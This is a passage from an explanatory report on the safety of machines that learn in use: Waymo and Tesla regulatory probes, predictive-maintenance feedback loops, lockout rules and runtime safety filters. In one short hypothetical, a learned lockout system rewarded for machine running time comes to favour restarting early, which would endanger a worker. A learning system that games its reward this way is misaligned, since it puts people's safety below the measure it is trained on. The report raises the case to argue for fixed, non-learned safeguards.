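The violations continued after the fix. By late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 of them, according to Blad, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that in one incident, on 12 January, the software did stop the taxi and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

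On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a new inquiry into school bus safety violations by Waymo robotaxis, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed an update to fix the problem. NHTSA wants to find out whether the update was adequate and what caused the later violations. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The NTSB has also been investigating how the taxis behave around school buses, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

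These accounts contain no evidence that individual taxis picked up the behaviour on the road. Waymo traced it to a design choice in the fleet's shared software, without saying whether retraining on fleet data contributed. But learning in use could have made the January incident worse. If the taxi had learned from the remote worker's answer, it would have come to treat a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms as safe to pass.

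### Tesla and the supervising driver

NHTSA has investigated Full Self-Driving for two kinds of failure. One investigation, begun in October 2024, examines crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, which can blind the system's cameras. The software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver to take over. NHTSA upgraded the investigation about a year and a half later to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian.

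In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Drivers therefore had to correct the system but had almost no time to do so. Tesla updated the detection software after the pedestrian's death, but a later analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

The regulator opened another inquiry in October 2025, into cars that ran red lights or drove into the wrong lane. It covered 2.88 million vehicles and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a report by the news agency Xinhua in Sina Auto's *US to investigate nearly 2.9 million Tesla cars with "Full Self-Driving"* (2026).

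These accounts also describe faults in shared software rather than cars that had changed their own driving. Outsiders can check little of this. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the regulator's page for the low-visibility inquiry were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

The low-visibility inquiry also revealed a problem for fleet learning. Tesla told the regulator that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, and a carmaker can't train on crashes it hasn't identified, however many journeys its fleet records. The regulator believes these limits may have led to under-reporting.

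## What can maintenance systems learn from machines, technicians and robots?

Maintenance systems learn mainly from sensor readings and repair records, with corrections from technicians. When a warning leads to a repair, nobody finds out whether the machine would have failed. The records then show no failure after the warning, so a system that learns from them can stop giving its best warnings. Toys and cars mostly don't have this problem. Maintenance workers also reach inside machines, so they need a way to lock off the power that no software can override.

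### From a sensor reading to a decision

A plant can repair machines after they break, service them at fixed intervals or act when their condition requires it. The third approach is predictive maintenance, which *SurvCF(t)* (2026) describes as a way to reduce breakdowns and unnecessary work. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) divides predictive maintenance models into those that predict how much longer equipment will last and those that predict the probability of failure within a set period.

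A pump with a worn bearing usually shakes more and runs hotter. Software reduces each hour of readings to a few numbers, and the repair records show whether the pump failed within, say, the next 30 days. A simple model might then calculate the probability of failure as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(6 − v − 0.05T))

where v is the vibration in millimetres per second and T is the number of degrees above the pump's normal temperature. Training chooses the constants that best fit past failures. With these invented constants, a pump with v = 2 and T = 0 has a 2% chance of failing, while one with v = 6 and T = 20 has a 73% chance.

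The plant still has to decide when to stop the pump. If a planned replacement costs $2,000 and a breakdown costs $10,000, replacing the pump saves money once the probability of a breakdown, p, exceeds 20%. The warning must also come early enough to act on. *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* (2025) covers predictions only 5 to 30 minutes ahead, which may be enough time for an orderly shutdown but not for the delivery of a spare part.

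A maintenance system can be useful despite many false alarms if missed failures cost much more. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov et al., 2026) tested a model on data from 5,045 Scania trucks, sorted into five classes by how soon a component would fail. The model correctly identified 51 of the 60 trucks in the most urgent class, but it also put 2,928 of the 4,903 trucks in the least urgent class there. The benchmark assigns a cost of 10 points to each of those false alarms and 500 to treating a truck about to fail as healthy, so a warning is worthwhile when the probability of imminent failure is as low as about 2%. The model's total cost was 37,733 points, compared with 56,100 for ignoring every truck and 49,671 for putting every truck in the most urgent class.

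### Why the model needs revising as equipment ages

*System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020) points out that a repaired machine moves to a new condition and then deteriorates along a different path. A new bearing in a ten-year-old pump may not behave like the same bearing in a new pump, so a model trained on new pumps can make wrong predictions about the bearing in the old one.

Ageing, temperature and mechanical stress make sensors drift, so calibration has to continue throughout a device's life, according to *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on very small devices. In one project the survey reviews, a device learned to correct its pressure sensor from occasional reference measurements.

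Without a fixed reference, a system can mistake wear for sensor drift. Suppose a pump's vibration rises by 2% a month, and the software warns when it is 20% above normal. If the software resets "normal" to last month's level each month, it will never warn, even though the vibration doubles in three years. The plant should therefore keep the original readings and compare new ones with them as well.

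Failures are also rare, which makes revision slow. Veloso et al. (2022), in *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance*, published sensor data from a train's air compressor, and the company's maintenance reports listed only three failures. Only one was an oil leak, and a model can't learn much about oil leaks from one example. Pooling records from many plants provides more examples, but the machines may differ in age and use.

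### How successful warnings erase themselves

Suppose a plant has 1,000 pumps, of which 100 would fail this year if nobody intervened. The model flags 80 of those and 40 healthy ones, and technicians replace all 120.

| | Pumps | Would fail if left alone | Failures in the new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and replaced | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 880 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

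The flagged pumps had a 67% risk of failure, but the records show no failures among them because they were replaced first. The other pumps failed at a rate of 2.3%. If the system counts the replaced pumps as healthy, it will learn that strong vibration is a sign of a safe pump, and next year it could leave 80 such pumps to fail.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed this problem with medicine in mind. In one of their examples, doctors take patients off a drug because a risk score shows that it makes emergency hospital admission more likely. A new score trained on the results then underestimates the drug's danger. Liley and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, repeated retraining can make the predictions swing between two values or settle at a value that predicts the model's own effect.

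Both outcomes are possible with the pumps. Suppose that 120 pumps vibrate strongly every year and two thirds of them would fail. If the plant replaces all of them whenever the predicted risk is above 50%, the prediction goes from 67% to 0% and back again, and 80 pumps fail every other year. If the plant instead replaces a share of them equal to the predicted risk p, the next prediction is

p_next = 0.67 × (1 − p)

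which settles at 40%. The plant then replaces 48 of the 120 pumps, and 48 of the remaining 72 fail. The prediction matches the records perfectly, so a check of its accuracy wouldn't reveal that anything was wrong.

Some maintenance predictions can be checked against the actual outcome, whatever the model predicted. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) describes a model that predicts how long vehicle repairs will take and learns from completed repairs, whose durations the workshop can record.

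### Recovering the missing outcomes

The plant can recover most of the lost information by examining the parts it removes. For example, technicians might open the 120 replaced pumps and find 80 badly worn bearings and 40 sound ones. This inspection takes time. A worn bearing might also have lasted another year, so the technician should record the amount of wear as well as a verdict. Inspection may miss faults that disappear when someone removes the pump, such as a loose mounting.

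Another remedy is to leave the outcome unknown. For a pump replaced after nine months, the system records only that it lasted at least nine months. Statisticians call such a record censored. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard way to include censored records. Suppose ten pumps start together. Two fail in month 6, the plant removes two working pumps in month 9 because it needs bigger ones, three fail in month 12, and three are still running after that. Eight of ten survived month 6, and three of the six pumps still in use survived month 12, so the estimated chance of lasting beyond a year is

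8/10 × 3/6 = 40%

Counting the two removed pumps as failures would give 30%, and counting them as survivors would give 50%. Discarding censored records makes lifetimes look too short, because the longest-lasting machines are the most likely to still be running when the plant replaces them. The plant would then replace machines too often.

The calculation assumes that the removed pumps were no more likely to fail than the others. That is reasonable when a plant replaces everything on a schedule, but wrong when it replaces pumps because they were vibrating. The model then has to account for the vibration. If the plant replaces every strongly vibrating pump early, the new records alone are not enough to work out how long such pumps would have lasted.

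A planned test can answer that. Liley and colleagues suggest withholding the score from a random group, so nobody acts on it and people can see the true outcomes. They acknowledge that this group loses the benefit of the warnings. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical plant operator who has a spare pump ready and deliberately ignores a warning to see whether it was right. If our plant did this with 12 randomly chosen flagged pumps, about eight would fail. Eight failures in 12 would put the true risk between about 35% and 90%, which is imprecise but enough to refute a model that predicts 0%.

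Such tests belong only on equipment whose failure can't hurt anyone, such as a cold-water pump with a spare beside it. The result may not apply to a pump that moves hot acid. For dangerous equipment, the plant has to rely on examining removed parts and on records from before the warnings began. Liley and colleagues caution that when an old model no longer fits, it can be hard to tell whether the equipment or the interventions have changed.

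*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) attributes the harm to treating unobserved outcomes as negative without checking them. A maintenance system should therefore have at least three labels for a pump (failed, survived and unknown), and a replaced pump should be labelled "unknown" until someone has looked inside.

### What technicians add

A technician can confirm a warning, override it or explain it. The explanation is often the most useful. If a technician dismisses a vibration warning without giving a reason, the system may learn to ignore strong vibration. When the technician also records that the vibration came from a compressor next door, the system can learn to check whether the compressor was running.

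*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes two companies where people use their experience with a maintenance system to improve it. In the chassis division of a German car manufacturer, operators received warnings when sensor readings crossed set thresholds. They inspected the machine, decided what to do and documented it, and teams of specialists adjusted the thresholds after false warnings or missed breakdowns. At a pump manufacturer, technicians and data analysts interpret unusual readings from customers' pumps together and meet the developers every week to improve the system. At both companies, people decide what the system learns. The car manufacturer's case is based on company documents and four interviews, so it shows how such feedback can work but not how much it helps.

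*Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations* (2022) tried to measure the benefit by adding experts' rules to a model that predicts computer failures. Predictions improved with more rules or experts, but the experts were simulated, so the test didn't account for technicians who get tired or close a work order with just "fixed" at the end of a shift.

Technicians also need to recognise when the system is wrong. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers looked for defects in products with the help of an AI. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. Workers with the heatmaps overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions and found 93.0% of defects, compared with 86.4% and 82.0% for the others. The benefit may be smaller in maintenance, because an explanation of a vibration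 signal is harder to check than a heatmap, which a worker can compare with the product at a glance.

### How false alarms change trust

False warnings were one of the main problems at the car manufacturer. Each one required an on-site inspection, so operators began to collect warnings and decide which were urgent. Herrmann notes that the false warnings risked eroding trust in the system.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reviews evidence that people respond more slowly and less often after frequent false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true.

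This makes rare failures especially difficult. In the pump example, one warning in three is false. Suppose instead that only 10 of the 1,000 pumps would fail, and the model still catches 80% of failures and flags the same share of healthy pumps. It would give 8 correct warnings and 44 false ones. If technicians respond to 15% of warnings because about 15% are true, but can't tell which warnings are true, they will act on only about one of the eight correct warnings.

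Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed failures. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) tested a failure predictor on a naval system from the shipbuilder Fincantieri and on a milling machine. The results depended heavily on the threshold, and a poor choice produced too many false alarms. A system that adjusts its own threshold in response to technicians' complaints could raise it too far, because they complain about false alarms every week and about missed failures perhaps once a year.

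### Claims and evidence

*AI-Powered Maintenance Alerts*, from the software company Oxmaint, advertises 94% prediction accuracy and 62% less unplanned downtime. These are the seller's own figures, and accuracy is a poor measure when most machines are healthy. In the pump example, a model that never gave a warning would be 90% accurate. The example's actual model is also 94% accurate, since it is right about 80 failing pumps and 860 healthy ones, but it misses a fifth of the failures and a third of its warnings are false.

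Industry Today's *AI Goes Mainstream on the Factory Floor* describes a 2026 survey by MaintainX, another seller of maintenance software, in which 75% of teams using AI reported a measurable return within six months. The teams judged their own returns, and their uses of AI included scheduling and saving knowledge as well as predicting failures.

Research results also need careful interpretation. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses a synthetic dataset about milling machines in which formulas determine most failures, so a model can do well by rediscovering the formulas. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that a prototype built on a language model gave one false and one redundant alarm in 20 tests on mostly healthy signals. According to the paper, a longer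 test would produce more false alarms, and comparison with existing systems is difficult.

Field use has been more modest. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes an assistant released early to some users of a commercial work-order system. It summarises a machine's history and recommends work. Fixed rules check its output, and it can't trigger any action itself. The study examined whether the assistant's conclusions followed from the records, but not whether the machines broke down less often.

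### Robots that inspect and repair

Inspection robots are already on sale. Two four-legged models, Boston Dynamics' Spot and ANYbotics' ANYmal, can walk through a plant with ordinary and thermal cameras and microphones to read gauges and look for hot spots or leaks. A person typically guides the robot along the route once. The robot then stores the route in memory and repeats it, like the car that saves a parking route.

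The main safety benefit of robots is that they let people stay away from hazards. *REDECA*, a review of AI in workplace safety, reports that robots in the oil and gas industry reduce workers' exposure to heat, pressure and confined spaces, but it gives no figures for injuries prevented. More frequent inspections also produce more data, and repeated readings from the same spot can reveal slow wear.

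Repair is harder because the robot has to touch the machine and may find something unexpected. At the JET fusion experiment in England, operators used a remotely controlled two-armed robot for many years to replace parts inside the reactor without entering the radioactive space. The operators supplied the skill and judgement.

Robots are beginning to learn parts of the job. With HIL-SERL, for example, robot arms learned to fit a timing belt. But those arms practised at a prepared workstation with new parts, while a repair robot would face rusted bolts, missing labels and undocumented earlier repairs. It could also damage evidence. If it replaces a bearing and throws the old one away, the plant loses its best chance to check whether the warning that prompted the repair was right.

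Forecasts in this field have been too optimistic before. In GE's *Child's Play* (2015), a GE scientist hoped for robots that would learn "like children do", and a GE vice president expected robots to totally disrupt some industries within five to eight years. A more realistic near-term use is for a robot to work beside a technician at an open machine, fetching tools, holding a heavy cover or taking photographs while the technician does the repair.

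### A hand inside the machine

Guards keep people away from moving parts during normal production, but maintenance workers remove the guards and reach inside the machine. The machine may still hold energy after someone turns it off, for example in a pressurized pipe, a charged capacitor or a raised arm that can fall.

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths. The descriptions of 24 mentioned maintenance on the robot. Of the 17 that specified the type of maintenance, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Workers may be tempted to leave the power on for such small jobs. In one case, a driverless forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. Most of the deaths apparently involved traditional industrial robots, so they don't measure the risk from robots that learn. *FACE Investigations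 Make Recommendations*, from NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, warns that injuries involving newer kinds of robot are poorly documented.

False alarms add to this danger. For each of the 40 unnecessary replacements in the pump example, someone has to open a machine that could have stayed closed. Correct warnings reduce the danger by turning emergency repairs into planned ones.

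The established protection is lockout. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the rule of the US workplace safety regulator, requires workers to go through these steps in order:

1. Identify the machine's energy sources and how to control them.
2. Shut the machine down in the normal way.
3. Isolate it from every energy source, for example by opening a disconnect switch or closing a valve.
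4. Put a lock on each isolating device.
5. Release, disconnect or restrain any stored energy.
6. Check that the isolation has worked before starting.

The isolating device must physically prevent the release of energy. The rule excludes push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices, so pressing the emergency stop doesn't count as isolation. Each lock must identify the worker who applied it. OSHA (1989) expected the rule to prevent about 122 deaths and 28,400 lost-workday injuries each year.

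### Why the lock must not depend on anything learned

Suppose a plant replaced the lock with a learned system that uses cameras to detect anyone inside a machine and prevent a restart. If the system made the dangerous mistake of allowing a restart with someone inside once in 10,000 jobs, a plant doing 20 jobs a day could expect this about once every 500 days.

A better model wouldn't solve the problem, because the plant couldn't verify it. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million jobs without a mistake, which would take this plant over 400 years. Every update to the model would put the old results in doubt. A learned system may also fail in the unusual situations that maintenance creates, for example when a panel blocks the camera or a worker lies under the machine. If the system earns reward for running time, it earns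 none while a machine that looks empty stands still, so learning will favour an early restart.

An open, locked switch cuts off the motor whatever the software has learned, but this protection depends on people, who may skip the lock or close the wrong valve. Learned software can help by listing the energy sources for a job, reminding a worker about trapped pressure or warning that camera images show no lock. It should only be able to add precautions, so even if it reports that everything is safe, the worker must still apply the lock and test the isolation.

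Locking off a pump does not stop a repair robot beside it, so a worker who services the robot has to lock off the robot as well. If the robot has to keep moving next to the worker, it needs power, so protection has to come from limits on its speed, its force and how close it can get to the worker.

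## What can limit the harm a machine does while it learns?

Engineers can let the learned part of a machine change and put a simpler, fixed part between it and the motors. The fixed part only has to detect when an action would break a limit, such as a minimum distance from a person, and replace that action with a safer one. This works well against collisions and excessive force as long as the fixed part has an accurate model of the machine. It does much less to prevent actions that are harmful because of their context, such as handing a child a bottle of pills.

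### A fixed part around a changing one

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and saved the aircraft. The system keeps predicting where a standard recovery manoeuvre would take the aircraft, and starts the manoeuvre when that path comes too close to the ground. It has no part in flying the mission. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use this case in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* to introduce the general method, run time assurance.

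The system would work the same way if a neural network were flying, so the maker doesn't have to verify the fixed part again each time the learned part changes. This is its main advantage for machines that learn in use. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the method adds to confidence in the main controller but can't replace it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such an arrangement for learned systems too complex to verify fully, though as a research agenda rather than a tested product.

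### How a safety filter works

A car heading toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away can no longer avoid it, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. A safety filter therefore needs a measure of whether the machine can still avoid harm. Engineers write this measure as a function h(x) of the machine's state x, and the safe set is every state with h(x) ≥ 0.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a suitable function is

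h = distance − v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed and a is its hardest braking. The second term is the stopping distance. At 10 m/s with a = 5 m/s², the car needs 10 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, h is 20 metres. If it is 8 metres away, h is −2 and a collision is inevitable.

The filter has to keep h from falling below zero. It does so by limiting how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

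Here α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as h does. If some available action meets this condition in every safe state, h is a control barrier function. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the general form as

∇h(x)ᵀ (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α · h(x)

where u is the action, f describes how the state changes without any action, and B describes how the action changes it. A machine that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition stays in the safe set.

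For the car, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, which is negative when the car brakes. The rate of change of h is therefore −v − vu/a, and the condition becomes

u ≤ a · (αh/v − 1)

With v = 10 m/s, a = 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, this gives:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 m | +5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
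| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter applies the allowed action closest to the learned policy's. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car accelerates at 50 metres, coasts at 30 metres and brakes at 20 metres. Full braking satisfies the condition anywhere in the safe set, so in this simple case at least one action is always allowed.

The constant α affects comfort. With α = 2, the ban on accelerating begins at 15 metres instead of 30, and the car brakes later and harder. In the ideal model, any positive α keeps the car safe, so the car could learn α from its owner without changing the stopping distance. In practice, a high α leaves less room for errors in the model, so the maker should cap it.

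### Simplex and shielding

The Simplex architecture switches between controllers instead of adjusting each action. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller to use. Engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers and updating control software while the system was running, which is close to what a learning machine needs.

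Suppose the monitor checks the same car every tenth of a second, and the learned policy again sets an acceleration of 2 m/s². At 12 metres, one more step of acceleration would leave the car 10.99 metres away at 10.2 m/s. It would need 10.4 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the step. At 11 metres, the same step would leave only 9.99 metres, so the safe controller takes over and brakes fully. The barrier filter would already be braking at 4.5 m/s² at 12 metres.

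Sudden switching can be uncomfortable and wear out parts, especially if control jumps back and forth near the limit. Some designs therefore keep the safe controller in charge until the machine meets a separate condition for release. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional version, the safe controller stays in charge forever once it takes over. Their version retrains the learned controller while the system runs and can then return control to it. They tried it on a ground rover among obstacles and on an artificial pancreas controller.

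Simplex also needs a safe state that the trusted controller can reach. A car can stop and a plane can circle, but a two-legged robot that freezes mid-step may fall on someone.

Shielding starts from logical rules. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues give two examples: a water tank should never hold less than 1 litre, and a valve should stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Suppose a maintenance robot has to follow both rules for the same tank. If up to 2 litres flow out per second and none flow in, opening the valve can drain 6 litres before the robot may close it again. Together, the rules therefore forbid the robot to open the valve when the tank holds less than 7 litres.

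A computer can work out in advance which actions are safe by treating the safety rules as a game against the surroundings, in which the machine must always have a safe move. The result, called a shield, either gives the learner a list of safe actions or corrects an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it. The shield works from the first day of learning, however badly the policy performs. The model of the surroundings can be coarse, but it has to include everything that could go wrong.

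| | Barrier filter | Simplex | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers must supply | Equations of motion and a safe set | A trusted controller and a test of whether it can still recover | Logical rules and a coarse model |
| How it intervenes | Adjusts the action as little as possible | Hands control to the trusted controller | Removes or replaces forbidden actions |
| Where it fits best | Braking, steering and arm movements | Machines with a known safe manoeuvre | Sequences of steps, such as operating valves |

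### Distance, speed and force around people

Factories have used simpler limits of this kind for years. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, added rules for robots that share a workspace with people, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated most of them. Feng and colleagues explain that the specification defines ways for people and robots to work together and lists how much force, pressure and energy parts of the body can tolerate.

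One approach is to make the robot slow down or stop before a person can reach it. The protective distance is roughly

S = v_h · (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + B + C + Z

where v_h is the person's speed, T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. B is how far the robot travels while braking, C is how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them, and Z allows for errors in measuring both positions.

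The usual value for v_h is 1.6 m/s. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. Let C be 0.2 metres and Z be 0.1. Then

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.19 metres

Now suppose the robot learns to work at 1.5 m/s with the same brakes. It takes 0.45 seconds to stop, and the protective distance grows to 1.67 metres. If the plant had marked out a fixed zone of 1.2 metres, the zone would now be too small, even though the robot had learned to work faster as intended. The plant therefore has to enforce a speed limit outside the learned policy, or have the safety system recalculate the distance from the robot's actual speed. A robot that learns to carry heavier loads also takes longer to stop, so it creates the same problem.

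The other approach allows contact but limits its force. ISO/TS 15066 permits up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, on a hand caught between the robot and something else, and up to 65 newtons on a face. For a brief knock on the hand, the limit is twice as high. Force limits can protect someone the cameras have missed, which distance monitoring can't do. But the values are for adult workers, so a maker can't use them to determine what is safe for a child. Force limits also offer little protection if the robot learns to pick up a knife.

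### Limits on the updates themselves

A filter checks actions one at a time. It can stop an arm from hitting someone, but it can't stop the robot from gradually forgetting how to release a caught sleeve. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that each update should also pass a series of checks before the robot adopts it:

1. The update changes the robot only a little, so that people can detect and reverse a mistake.
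2. The new version passes a trial in a simulator or a learned model of the world.
3. It performs no worse on a protected list of safety-critical skills.
4. It still pursues what the operator and user want, which matters most when the robot has written its own reward.

People can also pause learning, roll back what the robot has learned, and block any change to certain parts, such as a walking controller that has passed its tests.

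The third check is meant to stop new learning from overwriting rare safety skills. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces it.

The rule is easy to write down. For every protected skill k,

score_k(new version) ≥ score_k(old version)

It is harder to apply, because each score comes from a limited number of trials. Suppose a robot releases a sleeve successfully 99% of the time, and an update passes if the robot succeeds in at least 98 of 100 trials. An update that leaves the skill unchanged will fail about 8% of the time, while one that lowers the success rate to 95% will pass about 12% of the time. More trials would reduce both errors, but the robot would have to run them for every protected skill after every update.

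Comparing each version only with the previous one is also risky. If each update may lose 1% of the previous version's score, 50 updates can reduce a skill to about 60% of its original level. Small steps can add up to a large change in the same way, so the maker should compare each new version with the one that passed the original tests.

A robot should take smaller steps when it is less able to predict their effects. In an example from the survey, a humanoid gets a new gripper, but its simulator still models the old one. The robot should at first make only small changes to how it grasps, then larger ones as it gains experience with the new gripper.

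Rollback restores the software but not the world. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, point out that cancelling a task doesn't undo what the robot has already done. A robot that rolls back while it is carrying a pan of hot water still has to put the pan down. The older version may also fit the robot less well if its joints have worn since then. And if a bad lesson is in stored memory, restoring old parameters won't remove it, so the maker has to save and restore both together. (Who may order a rollback is a separate question.)

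Some parts of this scheme have worked on their own. The survey describes a humanoid that crossed a beam 20 centimetres wide 20 times without falling. Its engineers kept an understandable, physics-based planner for its footsteps and used learned components to adjust the steps and carry them out. Twenty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. ShieldAgent, which turns written safety policies into rules for checking software agents, caught 90.1% of violations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adapting it to check a robot's proposed updates, but at that rate it would miss about one bad update in ten.

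### When the fixed part is wrong

Hobbs and colleagues state that a filter's guarantee no longer holds when the real machine departs significantly from the model in the filter's equations. Suppose the car's brakes wear until they deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. At 10 m/s and 10 metres from an obstacle, the filter still calculates h = 0, which counts as safe. But the car needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s even with full braking.

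A machine's surroundings also change, for example when rain makes a road slippery or a family puts a rug on a smooth floor. A simulator that uses the same outdated model as the filter will have the same error, so an unsafe update can pass its trial in the simulator and the filter can then fail to stop the car. Nguyen and colleagues treat changes in a machine's body as a risk that software agents don't have.

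The filter could learn as well. The survey describes a method that learns the barrier function from safety data during operation and calculates how uncertain the result is. Nguyen and colleagues favour this because a safe set that engineers fix once will eventually be wrong. But then the filter, which was supposed to be simple and checked, also changes in use, and a bad lesson could loosen its limits. A compromise would be to let learning tighten the limits but never loosen them. The car could lower its estimate of *a* after a poor stop, but only a mechanic's brake test could raise it again.

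The fixed part can also cause harm by intervening. If the F-16's navigation unit failed, the recovery system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Engineers therefore designed the recovery system to check its inputs and stay inactive when a supporting system had failed.

Even with a correct model, a filter may have no acceptable action left, because safety conditions can conflict with the limits of the motors or brakes. Suppose the car carries a standing passenger and may not brake harder than 3 m/s². At 10 m/s, the filter in the table requires harder braking than that once the obstacle is less than 18 metres away, so no action satisfies both requirements. Using a = 3 in h from the start removes the conflict, but increases the stopping distance from 10 metres to 16.7. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi,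 Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides ways to check for such conflicts in advance, but only for machines whose motion follows linear equations.

### When limits make a machine useless

If every assumption is cautious, the machine is safer but less useful. With a protective distance of 1.19 metres, a robot in a narrow kitchen would spend much of its time waiting for people to leave.

A filter can also trap a machine. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a filter can create unwanted resting points and endless cycles, even when the original controller would always reach its goal. For example, if a post stands exactly between a robot and its charger, the filter may cancel all forward movement without adding sideways movement. The robot then avoids a collision but stays in front of the post until its battery runs out.

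People may respond to such failures by turning the protection off. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots disable it. The developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They measured when pilots would pull up and set the system to act later than that, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. This ranking suited trained pilots who were usually alert. Designers of a home robot that works near a toddler should probably accept many more false alarms.

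### Hazards of meaning

When a robot hands someone a bottle, its speed, force and distance can be the same whether the bottle contains juice or heart medicine, and whether the person is a nurse or a three-year-old. No function of the arm's position and speed can distinguish these cases. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, call this the difference between physical and semantic safety. Their examples include giving uncut blueberries to a one-year-old, serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and mixing bleach with ammonia while cleaning. They argue that it is infeasible to list all such hazards in advance and extremely hard to define a state x that would include them.

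A robot that learns in use can turn a harmless habit into one of these hazards. It might learn that a grandfather wants his pills on the low table every morning, then put them there on a day when a visiting grandchild could reach them. Each movement would pass the filter, and the update might pass every test of protected skills.

Some hazards depend on both what objects are and how they physically interact. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, a robot has to move a lamp whose cord is looped around the handle of a glass pitcher. Even if the arm stays well clear of the pitcher, the cord can drag it off the table.

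A model that interprets scenes can set the limits, and a conventional filter can enforce them. Tsai and colleagues review several experiments with this design. In one, the system restricted a robot arm differently when it carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge, and blocked it from putting a metal cup in a microwave. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, a system called CORE worked out rules from camera images and turned them into boundaries. Its failures came from misinterpreting the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

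Thirty trials are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest where the difficulty is. The fixed filter worked as intended, but the safety of the whole system depended on how a learned model interpreted the scene, which is much harder to verify.

Stopping isn't always safe either. In another experiment that Tsai and colleagues cite, an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller took the liquid into account, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and tilted the water by only 5.3 degrees. If the water had been boiling and a person had been nearby, the faster stop could have been more dangerous. The experiment tested a single movement by an arm fixed in place, so a walking robot might behave differently.

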